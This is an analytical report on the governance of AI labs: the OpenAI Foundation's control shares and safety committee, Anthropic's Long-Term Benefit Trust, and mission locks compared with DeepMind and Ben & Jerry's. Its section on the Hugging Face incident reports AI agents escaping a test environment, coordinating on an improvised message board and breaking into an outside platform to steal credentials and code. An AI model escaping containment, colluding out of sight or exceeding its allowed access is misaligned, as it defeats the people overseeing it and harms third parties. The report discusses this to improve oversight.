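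The comparison is good evidence that structure alone does not force a company to follow its mission. *Coming Soon* (Lévesque, 2026), a summary released two weeks earlier, makes the same claim. This agrees with the statute, which leaves the balance to directors. The stronger claim, that financial interest always wins, needs much more evidence. Outsiders rarely hear about a product that a board refused to approve, so the conflicts they can study are not a fair sample. The claim is also hard to disprove, because even a costly delay can be explained as protecting the company's reputation.

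Three companies are also too few to separate the effect of legal form from the need for capital. Lévesque notes that Anthropic had an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. That loss shows why Anthropic needs investors, but not how its directors have decided any particular conflict. A better test would include a PBC that can pay for its own research. OpenAI's changes of legal form allow a comparison over time, but its costs and the competition it faced grew over the same period.

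OpenAI's board acted against the company's financial interest when it dismissed Altman in 2023, but commercial pressure forced a reversal within days. The episode supports Lévesque's view that governance structures give way under pressure, but not the idea that directors always put money first.

Lévesque expects stock market listings to weaken the incentive to put the mission first, but also to create new opportunities for shareholder activism and enforcement. For example, under federal securities law, investors who lose money because a listed company made false statements about its safety work may be able to sue without meeting Delaware's $2 million threshold. That claim requires a false statement, however, so it would not apply to a company that openly cut its safety budget.

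### Stronger locks

Founders and investors can add terms that make a mission harder to remove. These terms differ mainly in who can enforce them.

| Lock | What it does | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Supermajority vote | Requires more than half of the votes to change the purpose | Any shareholder |
| Golden share | Lets the holder of one special share veto named decisions | The holder |
| Asset lock | Keeps the organisation's assets for its stated purpose | Usually a regulator |
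| Promise in a sale | Binds a buyer to terms the seller negotiated | Whoever the contract names |

A Delaware PBC can restore the old two-thirds requirement in its own charter. If outside investors hold 45% of the votes, they need just over 5% more to change the purpose by simple majority, but almost 22% more under a two-thirds rule. The clause should also cover mergers, moves to another state and transfers of important assets, or a simple majority could remove the mission by merging the company into one without it. A two-thirds rule would not have helped at MPower, where the two funds would have had enough votes to meet even an 80% requirement.

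A golden share avoids this weakness because its holder keeps the veto however many ordinary shares someone else buys. British governments used such shares in the 1980s to block unwanted takeovers of companies they had privatised. The American government obtained one in U.S. Steel in 2025, when Nippon Steel bought the company, and reportedly used it within months to block plans to end work at a plant in Illinois. In 2018, Ecosia, a German search engine that spends its profits on planting trees, gave a foundation a small stake with a veto, and its owners gave up the right to sell the company or take out profits.

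A safety funder could hold a golden share in a lab, or give it to a charity, so that the lab would need the holder's consent to change its purpose or sell its models. The holder could ask a court to stop a deal that went ahead without its consent, which is a better remedy than damages paid years later. But the veto covers only the decisions listed in the charter. If the lab keeps its stated purpose but spends ten times as much on capabilities work, the holder cannot veto the spending. Adding the annual budget to the list would solve that, but few investors would let a charity control the budget.

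The holder must also be willing to use the veto and able to pay for a lawsuit. Democracy Collaborative's *To Be or Not to Be a Nonprofit?* suggested a separate class of "mission shares" for OpenAI. ImpactAlpha's *Musk plays savior, Andreessen goes Marxist* proposes requiring every AI company to become a benefit corporation and adding a trust that must vote its shares in the public interest. Both proposals create votes meant to protect the mission, but the outcome still depends on who casts them.

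The standard example of an asset lock is Britain's community interest company. It can transfer assets only at full market value, to another organisation with an asset lock, or otherwise for the benefit of its community. It can pay shareholders at most 35% of its distributable profits. A regulator can investigate it and remove its directors. Delaware public benefit corporations have no comparable limit.

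An asset lock does more to preserve the value of a company's assets than to control how they are used. A community interest company that developed a powerful training method could sell it to a frontier lab at the market price and spend the money on its community. The sale would comply with the asset lock and still speed up capabilities work. The limit on dividends would also make it almost impossible for such a company to raise the billions that a frontier lab needs.

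### DeepMind's attempt to separate from Google

Founders have the most bargaining power before they sell. When Google bought DeepMind, a London AI lab, in 2014 for a reported £400 million, the founders obtained a promise that the military would not use the lab's technology, and an ethics board to oversee it. Google never published the agreement or the board's membership.

DeepMind's founders later spent years negotiating with Google for an independent legal structure, The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021. One idea was a legal form that nonprofits use, because the founders thought no single company should control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks that year. Instead, a committee of mostly senior Google executives would review the ethics of DeepMind's work.

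By then DeepMind had little to bargain with. Google owned all of it, paid for its research, and had written off £1.1 billion of its debts in 2019. The founders could threaten to resign, but they could not take the lab's computers, models or patents with them. Google could also reasonably object to giving up control of a lab it had spent so much on.

In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research team, which made a later separation even harder. About 200 employees signed a letter in 2024 asking the company to end its military contracts, and in 2025 Google dropped a public pledge not to build AI for weapons. DeepMind was still part of Google's parent company in 2026. Only the parties to the 2014 agreement could normally enforce it, and the founders who stayed had become Google's employees. None of them is known to have gone to court.

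### Ben & Jerry's independent board

Ben & Jerry's, an ice cream company known for its political campaigns, got much stronger terms in writing before its sale. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought it in 2000, the merger agreement created an independent board to protect its social mission and left finances and operations to Unilever. The agreement also preserved the company's charitable work, much of it done through the Ben & Jerry's Foundation.

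The arrangement lasted two decades without open conflict. In 2021, Ben & Jerry's decided to stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Unilever responded in 2022 by selling the Israeli rights to a local business, which continued the sales. The board sued Unilever and settled that year. Unilever could get around the board's decision because it owned the trademarks and could sell some of them.

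In a new lawsuit in 2024, Ben & Jerry's and its independent directors accused Unilever of censoring statements on Gaza and Donald Trump, removing a supportive chief executive, and failing to make payments it owed under the settlement. Unilever denied censorship and said the chief executive had resigned. In 2025 Unilever moved its ice cream business, including Ben & Jerry's, into a new company, Magnum. That December, the chair of the Ben & Jerry's board, Anuradha Mittal, lost her seat after the company introduced new rules on who could serve.

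In August 2026, a federal judge in New York dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of another. Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026) reports that the judge read the merger agreement as giving neither the independent directors nor the foundation a right to sue on the company's behalf, including over the appointment and removal of directors. The directors can still challenge the new eligibility rules and sue in their own names over the missing payments. Magnum has replaced Unilever as the main defendant (Inklebarger, 2026, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever*).

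Days later, Ben & Jerry's announced three new directors for the independent board and a plan to replace the foundation. Co-founder Ben Cohen told Wells-Spackman (2026), in *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch*, that the directors had been appointed improperly and that the changes would undermine the social mission. A company spokesperson replied that the appointments followed the merger agreement. *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored* (Harvey, 2026) reports that the foundation had already warned in July that it might not be able to keep operating without more money. Magnum said it remained committed to funding the foundation.

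Magnum denies that it has silenced the brand. The Straits Times' *Ben & Jerry's co-founder says brand being 'destroyed' by Magnum* (2026) quotes Magnum calling Ben & Jerry's a "bold voice for social justice". Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026) reports that Magnum also accuses Mittal of abusive and discriminatory conduct. Mittal is suing for defamation and says the companies vilified her for supporting Palestinian rights. An independent board needs some way to remove a director who mistreats staff. But if the owner writes the rules for removal, it can also use them against a director who opposes it.

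The founders of an AI lab could negotiate similar terms before a sale and avoid some of these problems. The contract could let a named charity sue on the lab's behalf and have an outside arbitrator decide whether to remove a director. The buyer could pay ten years of the charity's budget in advance, so the charity would not depend on the company it might have to sue. The contract should also require the charity's consent before the buyer transfers the lab's models or main technology, because Unilever got around the West Bank decision by selling rights that the independent board did not control.

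## Keeping a nonprofit in control

Ben & Jerry's has independent directors, but its owner can change the rules against them. A nonprofit can instead control a company and choose its directors. OpenAI's nonprofit has controlled its business since 2019, and until 2025 it had the final say over how managers ran the business. Now called the OpenAI Foundation, it controls the company through a special class of shares, on terms it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

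### The share that appoints the board

The OpenAI Foundation owns two kinds of stock in OpenAI. Its ordinary shares, 26% of the total when the restructuring closed in October 2025, give it part of the company's value. Its Class N stock gives it the sole right to appoint the company's directors and a right to remove them, so an investor who bought most of the ordinary shares could not elect any directors. Bracy and Aguilar (2026) point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell all its ordinary shares and still choose the board.

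Class N also works like a golden share. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell itself or its main assets, or issue more Class N stock. With a few exceptions, it also needs approval to create any other stock that votes on directors.

However, Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) reports that the company's charter also lets shareholders remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote. On the current board of nine, that is three directors. The Foundation would choose their replacements, so investors could not install their own candidates, but they could punish a director who had voted to delay a product.

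The Foundation's ordinary shares help protect the directors it appoints from removal. If each share has one vote and the Foundation votes its 26% against a removal, the other shareholders need about 90% of the remaining votes to reach two-thirds. If the Foundation had sold all its shares, it would still have the right to appoint directors, but the other shareholders would need only 67% of their votes to remove them.

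The Foundation can also give up its Class N stock. Investors cannot force it to, but the Foundation's board makes that decision, and most of the board's members are also directors of the company.

### How the plan to end nonprofit control failed

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed that the new company run the business by itself. The nonprofit would become a minority shareholder and have staff to pursue charitable work in health care, education and science. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had already opened a review, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was also investigating. Either could have gone to court to stop the nonprofit from giving up assets it held for the public.

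In April 2025, Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* urged them to do so, arguing that OpenAI's founders had deliberately given it an enforceable duty to put the public before investors. On 5 May, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would stay in control "after hearing from civic leaders" and talking with both attorneys general. Not For Private Gain replied in a second letter that the directors of a public benefit corporation would still have no primary duty to the mission. The final terms met that objection only for decisions about safety and security.

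### What California and Delaware required

The nonprofit signed the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) on 27 October. Delaware issued a statement of no objection the next day, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists nearly the same commitments as the memorandum.

| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to | Who can enforce it |
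|---|---|---|
| Mission over profit | On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission | The Foundation, by replacing directors; the attorneys general |
| Safety and Security Committee | This committee of the Foundation's board can require safety measures, up to halting a release, and has a right to approve the company's safety and security actions | The committee and the Foundation, under a contract with the company; the attorneys general |
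| Observation rights | The committee's chair stays off the company's board but may attend all its meetings and receives its papers | The Foundation; the attorneys general |
| Separate directors | Within a year, the chair and at least one other director serve only on the Foundation's board | The attorneys general |
| Notice of changes | The Foundation tells California at least 21 days before it consents to a change of control, a new mission or weaker Class N rights | The attorney general |
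| Public reporting | The company reports at least once a year on its progress towards the mission | The attorneys general |

In Delaware, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Disputes over California's memorandum go to the San Francisco Superior Court. The memorandum applies only to the state and the nonprofit, so donors, employees and users cannot sue under it. OpenAI cannot end it alone, but a future California attorney general could agree to end it.

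The notice period will matter if OpenAI sells shares to the public, which its finance chief told staff would happen in 2027 or sooner. Investors might want the Foundation to give up some control before the sale. California could then hire experts at the Foundation's expense and demand all the material facts. But the state has no veto, so it would have to go to court to block the change.

The memorandum also shows how little the nonprofit could do for itself. A deputy general counsel of OpenAI OpCo, part of the business, signed it for the nonprofit. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires only in March 2026.

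### What counts as a safety decision

The rule on mission over profit goes further than Delaware's law on public benefit corporations. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation deciding whether to release a dangerous model may weigh shareholders' losses from a delay against the danger, while OpenAI's directors may not consider those losses at all.

But the rule covers only "safety and security" issues, and Bracy notes that the company's charter does not define them. Releasing a dangerous model surely counts, but moving researchers from safety to products might not. Not For Private Gain also criticizes the rule for not explicitly covering lobbying, where commercial interests could conflict with the mission too.

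Directors can interpret the mission broadly. In his letter to employees accompanying OpenAI's May 2025 announcement, Altman wrote that making its services available to everyone was the best way to fulfil the mission, and that this required hundreds of billions of dollars. A director who agrees could argue that a delay harms humanity by reducing the revenue that pays for wider access. A funder negotiating a similar clause should therefore forbid directors to consider lost revenue, even if the company promises to spend its revenue on the mission.

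Outsiders also cannot tell exactly how far the committee's powers extend. Its authority comes from a September 2024 board resolution that OpenAI has not published, and the contract that gives the committee a right of approval is not public either.

### Who sits on the two boards

When the restructuring closed, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, the chair of the Safety and Security Committee, was the only Foundation director not also on the company's board. OpenAI said the overlap was meant "to avoid fragmented governance". Two separate boards could give managers conflicting instructions, but when the same people sit on both, the Foundation can discipline the company's board only if its directors are willing to discipline themselves. Altman, the chief executive, is on both boards, so he has a vote in the body that appoints his supervisors.

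In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation appointed a second separate director, Paul Christiano. He also joined the safety committee and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop training from human feedback. He later founded a nonprofit for alignment research and worked on testing advanced models for the US government. Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026) reports his view that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. This record makes him an unlikely choice for a company that wanted a compliant director.

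*OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign website that graded the company's first year, says the Foundation did the minimum at the last minute. The appointment came about seven weeks before the deadline, so "last minute" is a little unfair. But the Foundation did do the minimum, since two of its eleven directors are now outside the company's board, exactly the number the terms required. OpenAI had said that an existing director would move off the company's board, but it recruited someone new instead, so none of the company's directors had to leave.

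The other nine directors could still outvote Kolter and Christiano on the Foundation's board, and some of them have business ties to OpenAI. Before Christiano joined, Not For Private Gain (2026) counted six of ten directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. David Vélez, who runs a digital bank, and Robin Vince, who runs a financial services group, joined both boards in July 2026. Both of their companies are OpenAI customers.

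The report card also cites Altman's stakes, worth more than $2 billion, in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. Altman testified at Musk's trial that he had recused himself from such deals, according to Field and Lopatto (2026). The memorandum requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent, but the company's board decides who qualifies. A stronger term would give that decision to the two directors who sit only on the Foundation's board.

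### The word "safely"

Critics often cite a change in OpenAI's mission statement as proof that it has abandoned safety. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, compared the wording in OpenAI's tax returns. In the 2022 and 2023 returns, the mission was to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In the 2024 return, published in November 2025, it was to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity".

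Alnoor Ebrahim, the Tufts University professor who first noticed the change, argues that it will be hard to hold the two boards accountable for safety when neither organisation's mission mentions it. OpenAI says the new wording serves the same goal, and still discusses safety when explaining its mission elsewhere.

The change matters less legally than the report card implies, because a tax return only summarises a charity's purpose. Under the memorandum, both organisations must follow the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, which the restructuring did not change. Jennings's office describes that mission as including the "safe development and distribution" of the technology. Ebrahim's worry is still reasonable, because if directors may consider only the mission when they decide about safety, a mission that plainly included the word "safely" would leave them less room for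 argument.

The new wording also dropped the phrase about financial return. That change attracted less attention, but it may matter more to a funder worried about commercial pressure.

### The dissolved safety teams

The report card also says that OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams since the restructuring, but OpenAI broke up two of them, Superalignment and AGI Readiness, in 2024, before the restructuring. The report card's own longer account spreads the closures over about two years. Only the other two teams, Mission Alignment and Preparedness, could have been dissolved in the Foundation's first year.

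Kolter presented OpenAI's side at the trial in May 2026. He testified that about 200 people at OpenAI worked on safety and that other teams had taken on some of the Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams' research (Lopatto and Field, 2026). He listed Preparedness among the active teams. According to the report card, OpenAI closed that team shortly before a serious security incident that summer.

A safety team that has worked together for years may be better able to challenge a product launch than the same people scattered across the company, so counting safety staff isn't enough to judge whether they can do so. But the 2025 agreements don't require OpenAI to keep any particular team. A state or donor concerned about this could ask for notice before the company closes a team, as California gets for a change of mission.

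### The Hugging Face incident

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Not For Private Gain pieced together the events from reports by OpenAI and others:

- From 12 May, AI agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart exchanged messages on an improvised message board. About 1,200 agents eventually shared more than 70,000 messages and files.
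- On 27 June, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that they did not have to stop it.
- On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests three days later.
- About 700 agents then took part in the attack. Over one weekend, they carried out more than 17,000 actions, stole credentials and copied private code.
- OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had announced the break-in.

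OpenAI was not monitoring its models' written reasoning on these tests. It called the incident a possible "warning shot" for loss of control. It added safeguards and paused part of its training, then restarted its largest training run on 28 August.

The 2025 terms cover safety decisions like the one to resume testing. But the committee's best-known power, halting a release, could not have prevented the attack, because the models were still in development. Its broader authority to review development and require safety measures could have helped, but only if someone had told the committee about the earlier warnings. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing the investigation. It is not public whether the committee knew anything before the attack.

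The incident shows how much the committee depends on the company for information. OpenAI could partly fix this with a rule that staff must report any escape from a test environment to Kolter within a day. The incident does not show that nonprofit control makes a company more careless, because models from Anthropic and Meta also got into other organisations' systems during tests.

The committee also needs people who can understand such reports. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no sign in September that it had staff of its own. The memorandum requires the company to give the Foundation, free of charge, the people and resources it reasonably needs for its mission. The report card overstates this when it says the memorandum requires the Foundation to staff the committee properly. If the company and the Foundation disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's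 board decides, so it could already demand, for example, ten full-time engineers for the committee.

By July, the California attorney general's office had confirmed an investigation into OpenAI in reply to a records request from Bracy's coalition. According to the report card, which cites Politico, the office is also investigating the Hugging Face incident. Neither state is known to have sued over the 2025 terms.

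### Releases the committee has delayed

When the deal was announced, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the business. An obvious counterexample is that the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, although he returned within days.

Kolter testified that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models", and that its requests for more data before a final review had delayed others. He also said that nobody had resisted. This is the best evidence so far that the committee does more than approve what managers send it.

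This is still weak evidence. Kolter did not say publicly which models were involved, how long the delays lasted or what they cost. Those details matter because a week's delay to finish a test is routine, while a three-month delay in which a competitor takes customers would be a real sacrifice. The committee also existed for a year before the restructuring, so the delays may predate the new terms. The committee is not known to have blocked a release permanently.

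OpenAI could answer some of these questions in its first annual report on the mission, which it had not published when Not For Private Gain reviewed its compliance in September 2026. The memorandum does not require the report to mention the committee's decisions. States that negotiate similar terms should ask for a list of every delay, with its length and reason, to be published once the model is released.

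### A foundation that owns what it must restrain

The Foundation is now the largest charity in the United States by assets. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the Foundation's tax filing for the end of 2025. The Foundation then held about $140.2 billion of equity in OpenAI and rights, presumably the warrant, to another $26.8 billion of OpenAI shares. It had started that year with about $14 million.

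Nearly all the Foundation's wealth therefore depends on the company whose products it may have to stop. If halting a release cut OpenAI's value by 10%, the Foundation would lose about $14 billion on its equity alone, fourteen times the $1 billion it planned to spend in its first full year of grantmaking. The warrant adds to the problem because it pays out only after a very large rise in the share price. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the safety committee towards speed.

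The 2025 terms forbid this kind of reasoning because committee members may not consider stockholders' financial interests, and the Foundation is a stockholder. But a director may sincerely believe that spending $14 billion on medical research would save more lives than delaying a model to make it safer. The rule does not clearly exclude that argument, because it is about the mission.

OpenAI presents the Foundation's stake as an advantage because the charity's resources grow with the company. The stake also protects the Foundation's directors from removal, but the Foundation can appoint the board without it. The Foundation could therefore sell shares gradually and buy other investments. If most of its money were elsewhere, it could halt a release without losing much of the money for its own programmes. Selling too quickly might depress the share price, and the buyers would gain votes they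 could use to remove directors. But selling half the stake over several years would greatly reduce the Foundation's conflict of interest.

### What the Foundation pays for

In 2025, the Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations, roughly 0.025% of its year-end assets. That comparison is a little harsh, since it received its stake only in October. Taylor (2026) promised at least $1 billion over the next year in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, published in March 2026. A private foundation of the same size would generally have to pay out 5% a year, or more than $8 billion, but the OpenAI Foundation is a public charity, so the rule does not apply.

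The $1 billion is for four programmes: life sciences, jobs and the economy, community groups, and "AI resilience". It includes the first part of an older $25 billion promise, which has no published deadline, to fund work on curing diseases and AI resilience. The resilience programme, led by OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, covers AI's effects on children, protection against biological threats, and the safety of AI models, including independent tests, industry standards and basic research.

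Taylor gave no figure for any of these, so the share of the Foundation's grants going to safety is not public. The AI Safety Funder Bulletin's rough estimates imply about $250 million for AI safety in 2026, which would be a quarter of the $1 billion. The Foundation's other announcements have mostly covered subjects besides safety, such as grants to community organisations, help for cities, public health data and forecasts for small farmers.

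The Foundation's safety grants also create a conflict of interest for recipients. A research group that tests OpenAI's models with the Foundation's money may hesitate to publish a result that could lower the value of the Foundation's shares. The Foundation could reduce this pressure by giving several years of funding upfront and letting an outside panel choose the recipients.

The Foundation can also cause displacement inside OpenAI. In June 2026 it became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI. Not For Private Gain observes that Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to pay for their partnerships from company funds. If OpenAI's business would otherwise have paid too, the Foundation's money freed part of the business's budget for capabilities work. The Foundation could avoid this by refusing to fund any project that OpenAI's competitors pay for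 themselves.

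## A trust that elects the directors

The OpenAI Foundation would lose billions of dollars if a halted release made OpenAI less valuable. Anthropic tried to avoid that conflict by having the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), who have no financial stake in the company, choose most of its directors. The trust holds one special share that carries no right to profits. It has no public record of opposing Anthropic's managers, so the evidence about its strength comes from its rules, its appointments and the powers that Anthropic's founders gained when the company went public in November 2026.

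### How the trust works

American company law lets only shareholders elect, remove and sue directors, so Anthropic had to make the trust a shareholder. In 2023 it created Class T stock, which lets the trust elect and remove a set number of directors.

The LTBT is a purpose trust, which Delaware law allows to have an aim instead of beneficiaries. Morley, Berger and Simmerman explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that this aim matches Anthropic's own. Like the company's charter, the aim therefore permits capabilities work that the trustees consider responsible.

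Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then, the trustees have chosen new members after consulting the company. Trustees serve one-year terms, and Zinner reports that they can be reappointed without limit. Short terms make it easy to replace a trustee who has lost interest. But a trustee who wants to confront management has to keep the support of the other trustees, who can decline to reappoint them.

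Because the trust has no beneficiaries, its rules must give someone else the right to enforce it. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who all advised Anthropic on the design, write that this right belongs to the company and to groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough. A safety donor without shares can't sue trustees who neglect the mission. The company can, but it has little reason to sue trustees who leave it alone. A funder helping to design a similar trust could ask that a named charity have the same right.

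The trustees have no authority over Anthropic's strategy or daily management, according to the company's filing for its share offering, as reported in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). If the trustees think a new model needs two more months of testing and the board disagrees, the trustees can advise the directors to wait. If that fails, they can replace the directors they elected with people who will vote for a delay. The trustees would need time to find candidates, who would then have to learn the facts, and Anthropic might release the model first. OpenAI's safety committee, by contrast, can halt a release directly.

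The trustees can request any information reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose, but Anthropic can refuse in order to protect customers' confidential data or avoid clearly excessive expense. Anthropic must also tell them in advance about certain major decisions. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the blogger loops (2026), gives two examples from the charter then in force: the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of the shares.

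Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as able to block important decisions, but Anthropic's 2023 description mentions only a right to notice. On those terms, the trust can block a decision only through its directors' votes.

### Why Anthropic built it

Anthropic based the design on the economic idea of an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. A customer who dislikes Anthropic's prices can negotiate or leave, but a member of the public harmed by an AI-assisted attack never had a contract with the company. Anthropic thought AI could create unusually large externalities before laws adapted. Its status as a public benefit corporation allowed directors to consider the public's interests but did not make them accountable to anyone representing the public.

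Anthropic wanted the trust to concentrate on extreme risks. The trust could, for example, make sure that Anthropic's leaders had reasons to test future models for catastrophic dangers, or to protect the models from theft by foreign governments, before trying to be first to market. Anthropic did not expect the trust to intervene in ordinary business, where the company thought safety and commercial success usually supported each other.

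The trust would elect one of Anthropic's five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. In any case, it would elect a majority within four years. Anthropic explained the delay by saying that a young company may work better with simple governance, and that a gradual start would leave time to correct mistakes in an untested structure.

For the same reason, Anthropic included "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would rise as the trust gained more seats. Anthropic called the whole arrangement an experiment and said it was not ready to recommend it to other companies.

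The trustees choose their own successors, so if nobody could change the trust, an incompetent or self-interested group could control a frontier lab for decades. But the more easily shareholders can overrule the trustees, the less the trustees can do that shareholders dislike.

### Electing the directors

Anthropic's 2021 investment documents included an earlier version of the trust, which was due to elect its first director in 2023. The trust's first director joined the board in 2024. By April 2026, the trust had filled four of the board's seven seats.

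| Director | Background | Joined the board |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Kreps | Co-founder of the data software company Confluent | May 2024 (left May 2026) |
| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | May 2025 |
| Chris Liddell | Former finance chief of Microsoft and White House official | February 2026 |
| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of the drug company Novartis | April 2026 |

Anthropic's announcement did not say who had appointed Liddell, but loops worked out by elimination that it must have been the trust. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, who represented investors.

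Directors chosen by the trust held a majority for only about a month. Kreps resigned in May 2026, perhaps because of a conflict of interest, leaving three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by others. Under the charter at the time, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. If the trust's three directors had voted to delay a model and the other three had disagreed, he could have decided the matter.

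Kreps's seat was still empty on 7 October, about five months later. Only the trustees could fill it, and without it they lacked their majority while Anthropic was preparing for one of the largest share offerings ever. They may have been looking for a particularly good candidate, but a trust with this power should have a deadline for filling vacancies or a reserve candidate who can step in at once.

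The trust's majority may have a further limit. According to Zinner, one of its four seats has an additional approval requirement. If someone other than the trustees must give that approval, the trustees can fill only three of the seven seats by themselves, one short of a majority. A funder assessing the trust should find out who gives the approval.

None of these four directors came from AI safety research. They have all run or overseen large organisations, which is useful experience on the board of a company that spends tens of billions of dollars a year. It might also make them harder to intimidate than the inexperienced OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023. However, they would have to rely on others to judge whether a model was dangerous, and most people with detailed knowledge of Anthropic's models work for its managers.

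### Who the trustees are

The first trustees were:

- Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher
- Jason Matheny, head of the policy research institute RAND
- Neil Buddy Shah, head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity
- Kanika Bahl, head of Evidence Action, another global health charity
- Zach Robinson, interim head of Effective Ventures' American charity.

Only Shah, the chair, was still a trustee in October 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, lists three others. Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, whose appointment Anthropic (2026) announced on 9 July, led the US Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis. Christopher Stubbs is a physicist who advises the US government on defence and technology. The fifth seat was empty.

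The trust's membership has therefore shifted towards people from policy and public service, although it never had many AI safety specialists. Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, was the only alignment researcher among the first five trustees, and no current trustee comes from that field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, writes that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

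Bernanke knows more than most safety researchers about making unpopular decisions under pressure, and Fontaine's field matters if governments try to steal or control AI models. But the trust's unusual power is easiest to justify by the extreme risks Anthropic described in 2023. Trustees without technical expertise may not recognise such a risk until Anthropic's own staff tell them about it. The trust could add one or two alignment researchers as trustees, or ask Anthropic for resources to hire its own.

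The most awkward departure was that of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job affected his decisions as a trustee. But Anthropic describes trustees as independent of its management, and that is less convincing if they can move directly into management. A rule that trustees cannot work for the company for two years after leaving would address this with few drawbacks.

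### Anthropic's five classes of stock

Before the offering, common shareholders elected two directors and a group of investors elected one. The new charter replaced this with a single general vote for three seats and gave the founders control of that vote.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other ordinary shareholders | One per share, but together never more than 49.9% of the general vote while Class F exists | Yes |
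| F | A holding company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and can remove four of seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |

At Anthropic, Class N shares keep large suppliers and investors out of shareholder votes. If the holder sells the shares to an unrelated buyer, they convert to Class A and regain their votes. Class N does almost the opposite at OpenAI, where it gives the OpenAI Foundation the power to appoint the board.

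The founders own Class F through a limited liability company, and a majority of them must agree on how to use it. If they cannot agree, the share's votes follow how Class A holders voted, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Issuing more stock does not dilute the founders' 50.1%. Class F lapses once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The trust's Class T share has no expiry date.

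By a rough calculation, the public bought little control. A valuation of $1.5 trillion at $83 a share implies about 18 billion shares. Amazon and Google together hold about 28% of them, as Class N. Anthropic has put another 846.8 million Class N shares into its Public Benefit Fund, a new charitable fund separate from the trust. Subtracting these and the other Class N shares that Anthropic sold to business partners in November leaves about 12 billion Class A shares. The public offering's 1.127 billion shares are about 9% of those. Buyers paid $93.5 billion for roughly 5% of the general vote and no say over the trust's four directors.

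This protects Anthropic's mission from activist investors, who often buy a few per cent of a company's stock and campaign for seats on its board to push for higher profits. At Anthropic, they could buy every Class A share that the founders do not own and still lose the vote. But the founders can now elect the three directors whom the trust does not choose, and they need the support of only one of the trust's four directors for a majority.

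### Who can change or end the trust

The 2023 terms that Morley and colleagues described allow changes in three ways:

- The trustees and the shareholders can agree on a change.
- The trustees and the directors can agree on a change, but only until the trust gains the power to elect a majority of the board.
- A supermajority of shareholders can make a change without the trustees.

In February 2026, the trust gained the right to elect four of the seven directors. If the terms stayed the same, that closed the second route, so every change now needs shareholders' support. Neither Anthropic nor its lawyers gave the size of the supermajority when they explained the design.

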